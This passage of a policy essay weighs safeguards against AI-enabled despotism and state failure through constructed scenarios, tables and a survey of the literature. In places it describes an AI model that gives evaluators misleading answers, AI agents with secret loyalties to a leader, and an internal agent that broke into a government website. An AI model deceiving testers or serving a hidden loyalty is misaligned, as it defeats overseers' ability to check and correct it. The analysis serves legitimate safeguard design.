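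Companies would then lobby reluctant countries to accept the cheapest auditor, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge. Sharing only the evidence would be safer. For example, a developer could run one set of tests with one auditor and send the full results to both Illinois and California, and each state would decide for itself whether the model was safe enough.

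## Testing the combined safeguards against both failures

Safeguards that work separately can still fail together, because one often depends on another. Bullock and colleagues urge policymakers to rehearse failures before they happen, and the three scenarios below do this. All three are hypothetical, and their figures are illustrative. Each takes place in a democracy that has already adopted most of the safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must explain why the available corrections fail. Each scenario therefore follows the corrections until one fails.

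### Constructed scenario: a leader replaces officials with loyal AI

A president wins an election by promising cheaper government. Her office replaces 2,000 officials a month across the tax agency, the police and the benefits agency with AI agents, which take instructions from a single account in her office. After 20 months, it has replaced 40,000 officials. Then, ten months before the next election, it tells the tax agency's AI agents to audit everyone who donated to the opposition.

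The first safeguard is the rule that several offices must approve any change in who can instruct government AI. It applies in the first month, when the president's office asks for sole control of the account. To block the request, the heads of those offices have to refuse it, or the legislature has to withhold the money. They have plenty of time to act, because nobody has misused the agents yet and most officials are still in their jobs.

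The programme becomes harder to reverse as officials leave. Suppose the government can recruit and train 500 officials a month. If the legislature stops the programme after three months, it has 6,000 posts to refill, which takes a year. After 20 months, it would have 40,000 posts to refill, which would take nearly seven years. Switching off the agents at that point would also stop tax collection and benefit payments, so legislators who object would have no practical alternative to keeping them. A yearly limit on how many posts an agency may automate, based on how fast it could refill them, would keep the legislature able to reverse the programme.

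Once the audit order goes out, the remaining safeguards must work within days or weeks. Law-following agents might not refuse the order, because auditing one donor is lawful and each agent sees only its own cases. The national auditor could find the order in the log and challenge it in court. But if the court took 206 days, as the appeals court did over Anthropic's exclusion, the opposition would have about three months left to reassure its donors before the election.

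The chain most probably breaks at the approving offices, well before the audits. If the president appointed most of their heads, they may approve the request in good faith, because the savings are real and nobody has broken the law. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, lists "symbolic safeguards" among the characteristics of authoritarianism that AI can strengthen in any political system. It also concludes that AI need not be accurate or advanced to have this effect, so a leader could start using it this way well before AGI exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives another reason to act early, because a regime could make the loyalty of AI supporters permanent much more easily than that of human supporters, who can lose faith in it.

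### Constructed scenario: a company outgrows its supervisors

One company's AI is far better than any rival's at most office work. It runs the tax agency's systems and drafts much of the evidence that the AI regulator relies on. The company has kept its newest model for internal use, and an outside evaluator stationed there reports that the model gives testers misleading answers. When the regulator asks for access, the company cites trade secrets and mentions that its contract with the tax agency is about to expire.

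The first safeguard, the evaluator's report, works. The public testing institute now has to examine the model, and the regulator has to restrict its use if the report is right. They have 90 days by law. If AI capability doubles every four months, the company's best system could become about 1.7 times as capable during the review. If the company has kept the model to itself for eight months, the model could be two doublings ahead of anything the institute can use to check it.

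The regulator's real difficulty is that the tax agency cannot manage without the company. A government can afford a confrontation with a supplier only if

notice period + time on a fallback system ≥ time needed to switch supplier

Suppose the company must give one month's notice, an older model could run the tax system for four months, and switching would take 14 months. The government would then have no model to run the system for nine months, so it would have to give in to the company or risk losing much of a year's revenue. A contract requiring ten months' notice would close the gap, provided a court could make the company honour it.

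The American defence department replaced most of Anthropic's systems within months, but OpenAI and Google had comparable models to offer. In this scenario, no other supplier has a comparable model.

The chain therefore breaks at the tax agency, whose managers signed a convenient contract years earlier. It could also have broken inside the company. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), in its summary of *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes leaders of AI projects as the greatest source of secret loyalties, especially if they have replaced their employees with AI loyal only to them. An evaluator in such a company would have few employees to question, so they would need direct access to its records.

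The president might respond by seizing the company. This would end the state's dependence on the company but give her office the country's best AI, which she could use to carry out the previous scenario. The legislature could instead let a court appoint an administrator who keeps the services running and takes orders from neither the president nor the shareholders. Britain did something similar in 2021, when a special administrator kept the failed energy company Bulb supplying more than 1.5 million customers. An AI developer would be much harder to run this way, because most of the engineers who understand its models would be its employees.

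### Constructed scenario: agents overwhelm courts, tax offices and police

Anyone can now download an agent that does competent legal and accounting work. The courts used to receive 5,000 cases a month and can decide 6,000, but filings are growing by 10 percent a month. The tax office faces thousands of new company structures, each of which takes an inspector days to understand. The police receive convincing reports of crimes that never happened.

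Adaptive regulation should apply first here, through a trigger that lets courts use AI to decide small, reversible claims while judges keep the serious ones. Court administrators have to prepare the system, and legislators have to authorise it in advance. What the trigger measures determines how much time they have, and so whether they could finish a system that takes, for example, six months to set up.

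| Trigger | Month it is met | Month the system starts | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog exceeds one month's work | 6 | 12 | About 46,000 cases |
| Filings grow by 10 percent for three months running | 3 | 9 | About 21,000 cases |

Both triggers respond to the same flood, but with the one that measures filings, the backlog the courts face when help arrives is less than half as large. The tax office could use a similar early sign, such as a jump in the number of new companies per taxpayer.

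The combined safeguards are likely to fail at the line between small and serious cases. Administrators with an eight-month backlog will want to move that line. They might first classify parking disputes as small, then unpaid rent, and finally evictions. Each step would shorten the backlog, and the courts could still report that judges decide every serious case. The legislature should therefore set the categories by law and let administrators change only the staffing and the software.

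*The Shattered Leviathan*, a 2026 reply to Bullock and colleagues, argues that their framework overlooks people who want to destroy institutions rather than rule them. Its main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 members and over $1 billion in assets, which killed 13 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, such attackers need to succeed only once, and the police may have hours rather than months to stop them.

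The essay considers three remedies: closely monitoring what people ask AI systems, controlling the answers, and ideologically vetting anyone who helps oversee AI. It acknowledges that these could lead to despotism, while doing nothing could lead to an absent state. Vetting seems to involve the worst trade-off. Many of Aum's members were respected in their communities and might have passed, and a leader could use vetting to remove critics from every oversight body. Checks on who buys dangerous chemicals or synthetic DNA would intrude on far fewer people.

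An overwhelmed government may also ask for emergency powers and one central AI system to restore order. Voters who have waited a year for a court date might well agree, and the country could then move from state failure towards the loyal AI of the first scenario.

### Which safeguards help with one failure and worsen the other

| Safeguard | Against despotism | Against state failure |
|---|---|---|
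| Officials decide high-stakes cases | Helps: they can refuse unlawful orders | Can worsen: cases move more slowly |
| Several offices approve sensitive uses | Helps: no one person commands the AI | Can worsen: urgent action waits |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Helps: abuse leaves evidence | Helps a little: investigators find faults sooner |
| Law-following AI | Helps: agents refuse clear crimes | Can worsen: agents also refuse some lawful orders |
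| Public testing institutes | Can worsen: the executive learns of dangerous abilities first | Helps: the state can judge companies' claims |
| Government-owned models and computers | Worsens: no supplier can refuse | Helps: no supplier can withdraw |
| Faster administration through AI | Worsens: one office can enforce more rules | Helps: services keep up with demand |
| Identity systems and linked records | Worsens: officials can follow individuals | Helps: agencies can stop fraud |
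| Structured transparency | Helps: officials see less personal data | Helps: agencies still get answers |
| Rules with triggers and reviews | Can worsen: a leader may tighten them against opponents | Helps: rules keep pace with AI |
| Independent auditors | Helps: knowledge is not all in one office | Helps: supervision does not rest on the state's staff alone |
| Several AI suppliers | Helps: a hidden loyalty spreads less far | Helps: the state can switch |
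| Open release of capable models | Helps: critics and courts have AI too | Worsens: so do attackers and tax evaders |

Only logs, structured transparency, independent auditors and the use of several suppliers help against both despotism and state failure, so they are the easiest safeguards to recommend. They are not enough by themselves, because none of them lets a court decide more cases or stops an official from obeying an unlawful order. A government also needs some of the riskier safeguards and must pair each with a specific limit. For example, faster administration is much safer if officials still decide who loses a benefit.

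### Where the safeguards conflict

The state needs access to models to find dangers, but testers need a version without safeguards, which is also the version most useful to a secret police. Surveillance creates the same conflict. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that better surveillance could expose bioterrorists or a group planning a coup. But if the plotters already run the government, they also control the surveillance. Tools for detecting abuse by the executive should therefore belong to a body outside it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose independent oversight bodies that can compel documents and testimony. They also propose public AI infrastructure, so that neither states nor citizens depend entirely on companies. This infrastructure protects liberty only if courts, legislators and universities control parts of it, since a ministry could otherwise take all of it.

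Central control of AI keeps dangerous capabilities away from attackers, while wide diffusion stops one group from monopolising them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, neither approach is automatically safe. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favours diffusion, arguing that restriction is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while a resilient society has many defences. It warns that governments may have to take more extreme measures later if they do not invest in those defences now.

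Timing is difficult because securing old software and screening DNA orders could take years, and a dangerous model may arrive first. A reasonable compromise is a short delay in which defenders get the model before everyone else. Nobody can undo a mistaken release once people have downloaded the model. But a company or government that profits from a restriction will want to keep it, so the delay should apply only to specific dangerous abilities and end on a fixed date.

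Review takes time, and who benefits from the delay depends on the case. Each week of review protected the public when the president wanted sole control of the government's AI, but harmed the public when the courts had a growing backlog. Legislators should therefore ask who gains from waiting before they add or remove a review.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend sunset clauses on AI's authority to make decisions, which would force a review on a set date. But if the legislature is deadlocked on that date, the agency must still pay pensions. The AI's authority could shrink by default rather than expire, so that it could still approve payments but not refuse or end them. A deadlock would then cost the government money but leave claimants unharmed.

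### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the most serious case against relying on these safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people keep institutions working for them, partly through deliberate acts such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reasons to educate them, keep them healthy and avoid provoking them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because no state has ever existed without it.

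AI could end a government's dependence on its citizens without a coup or a rebellion by machines. More than four fifths of American federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself largely by taxing a few companies, and AI could staff its police and draft its laws. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the same problem "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts many oil producers. They argue that powerful people who no longer profit from a healthy, educated population will stop investing in one. On this view, courts, auditors and human oversight all depend on bargaining power that people are about to lose.

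The obvious remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. More direct democracy could leave the state more exposed to manipulation. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* illustrates this with a fictional referendum in which, after a flood of AI-generated persuasion, 58 percent of voters approve a measure that sets off a constitutional crisis. Breaking up large companies would not be enough either. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool but writes that the loss of mutual dependence does not require a monopoly, so it could happen with many competing suppliers.

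Kulveit and colleagues say that compulsory human oversight, like some other measures, will probably serve "mostly as stopgaps". They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The history of oil gives some reason for hope. Most published research finds that resource wealth harms democracy, but several credible studies find no effect, or an effect only under certain conditions. Norway was a stable democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and remained one. Institutions built before the money arrives may survive it, which is a reason to adopt safeguards early. But Norway still needs its people to work and defend the country, so it has not faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which a state no longer depends on its people at all.

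Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people will resist this. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and that they say little about strikes, protest movements or political conflict. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals who can organise, as Hollywood writers did in 2023 when they went on strike and won limits on how studios use AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

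This argument is good for the next few years but weaker for the period that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička's historical example, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, adds little support, since he accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. People may lose the leverage they have now, so they should use it to obtain protections that are hard to remove.

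One safeguard would combine adaptive regulation with the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track, such as AI's share of the economy and its role in the security forces. A law could require a public review and a legislative vote if less than half of government revenue came from people's work and spending. It could also set a minimum number of human police officers and soldiers. Bullock and colleagues mention economists who expect some "nostalgic" jobs to survive because people prefer human decision-makers, but a legal minimum would be more reliable than that preference.

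AI could also make citizens more effective. *Building Political Superintelligence* argues that AI could give everyone expert political help and make representatives more faithful to voters. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. Such tools would help people notice that they were losing influence and organise against it. They are most useful while a government still needs its citizens, because they would not restore that need once it was gone.

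### Rivals who skip oversight

Competition could remove the safeguards even if everyone wanted to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those that let AI decide. Countries face the same pressure, and the strongest economies could end up being those where people have the least influence.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI makes economies grow. Suppose oversight reduces a country's growth rate by a tenth. If growth would otherwise be 3 percent a year, the economy will be about 6 percent smaller after 20 years than without oversight, which most voters might accept. If AI had raised growth to 30 percent a year, the same proportional reduction would leave the economy 37 percent smaller after 20 years, and a rival without oversight could use its extra wealth to build a stronger army.

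Oversight does not have to slow the whole economy, however. In the benefits agency described earlier, reviewing fraud flags and terminations took a small fraction of the staff needed to check every routine payment. Having an official decide who loses housing support does not put a country behind in an arms race. The pressure to reduce oversight is far greater in cyber defence, weapons and AI research, where a rival may gain from a lead of a few months.

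Rules that bind every company in a country would also stop domestic competitors from undercutting one another. Foreign rivals are harder to deal with, and Kulveit and colleagues think success will depend on international coordination. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory offers a partial answer by predicting that states balanced by a strong society build more capacity than despotic ones. But in their model, the state grows because it has to keep up with its people. A government that gets all the capacity it wants from AI might not need that rivalry, so we can't conclude from the theory that free countries will win.

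### Safeguards that depend on the people they restrain

The safeguards depend on politicians and executives maintaining rules that limit their own power. President Trump dismissed inspectors general whose job was to investigate his administration, and Anthropic rewrote its own promise to pause. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that most proposals for governing AI depend on unstated assumptions, including that institutions already work.

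Fewer countries now meet that condition. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, just over a quarter of the world's people live in electoral or liberal democracies, down from almost half in 2016. India probably accounts for much of the fall, because V-Dem stopped classifying it as a democracy during that period. Even so, twice as many countries are moving towards autocracy as towards democracy, according to the essay.

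*Democracy Isn’t Ready for the AI Revolution* describes civil society, the rule of law and organised political parties as a "protective belt" around democracy, but warns that this belt depends on the underlying distribution of power. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, expects the dangers to reinforce each other. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, she says economic losses weaken people's resistance to a power grab, while AI also makes it harder for them to understand what is happening. She prefers measures that work against several dangers at once, such as stronger checks and balances.

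The best reply is that leaders seldom know how long they will hold power. A party that may soon be in opposition gains from courts and auditors it cannot control, because they will protect it later. American politicians will be in this position from January 2027, when the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 take their seats under a Republican president. They could agree on limits that take effect when the next presidential term begins in January 2029, since neither party knows who will be in office then. This would leave two years without the limits, though Congress could start the least controversial ones, such as logging, at once.

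This reply works only for leaders who think they can lose power. A president with loyal AI in the police and the tax agency might expect to stay in power indefinitely and see no reason to protect the opposition. Limits on who commands government AI therefore need to be in place before large-scale automation.

### The case that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think much of this alarm rests on a mistake about speed. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of a separate, superintelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They argue that a new capability changes little until companies have built products around it, reorganised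 their work and dealt with regulation. In an interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (Persuasion, 2026), Narayanan said he expected this to take decades, not months or years, which would give ordinary institutions time to adapt.

Evidence from business partly supports them. Mint's *Here’s how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* (2026) reports that three quarters of 801 executives in a Wharton study saw positive returns on AI. Yet there was no clear productivity surge across the economy, and most people's jobs had not fundamentally changed. Software development was the main exception. The rebuttal *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, but the reason for its popularity doesn't affect whether it is right.

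A stronger reply is that several of the dangers do not require AI to spread through the economy. The agent that broke into the Medicare website was an internal OpenAI system that no customer used. A president can order the police to adopt AI even if most businesses have not. In the overload scenario, slow adoption by the courts makes matters worse, because the people who file cases adopt AI faster. The average speed of adoption matters less than the gap between the fastest users and the institutions that have to respond to them.

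Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the wider economy, and governments should allow for that. A later leader could misuse emergency powers and identity databases created for a crisis that never came. Many other safeguards would be worth having however fast AI spreads, since Robodebt caused harm with software far less capable than today's AI.
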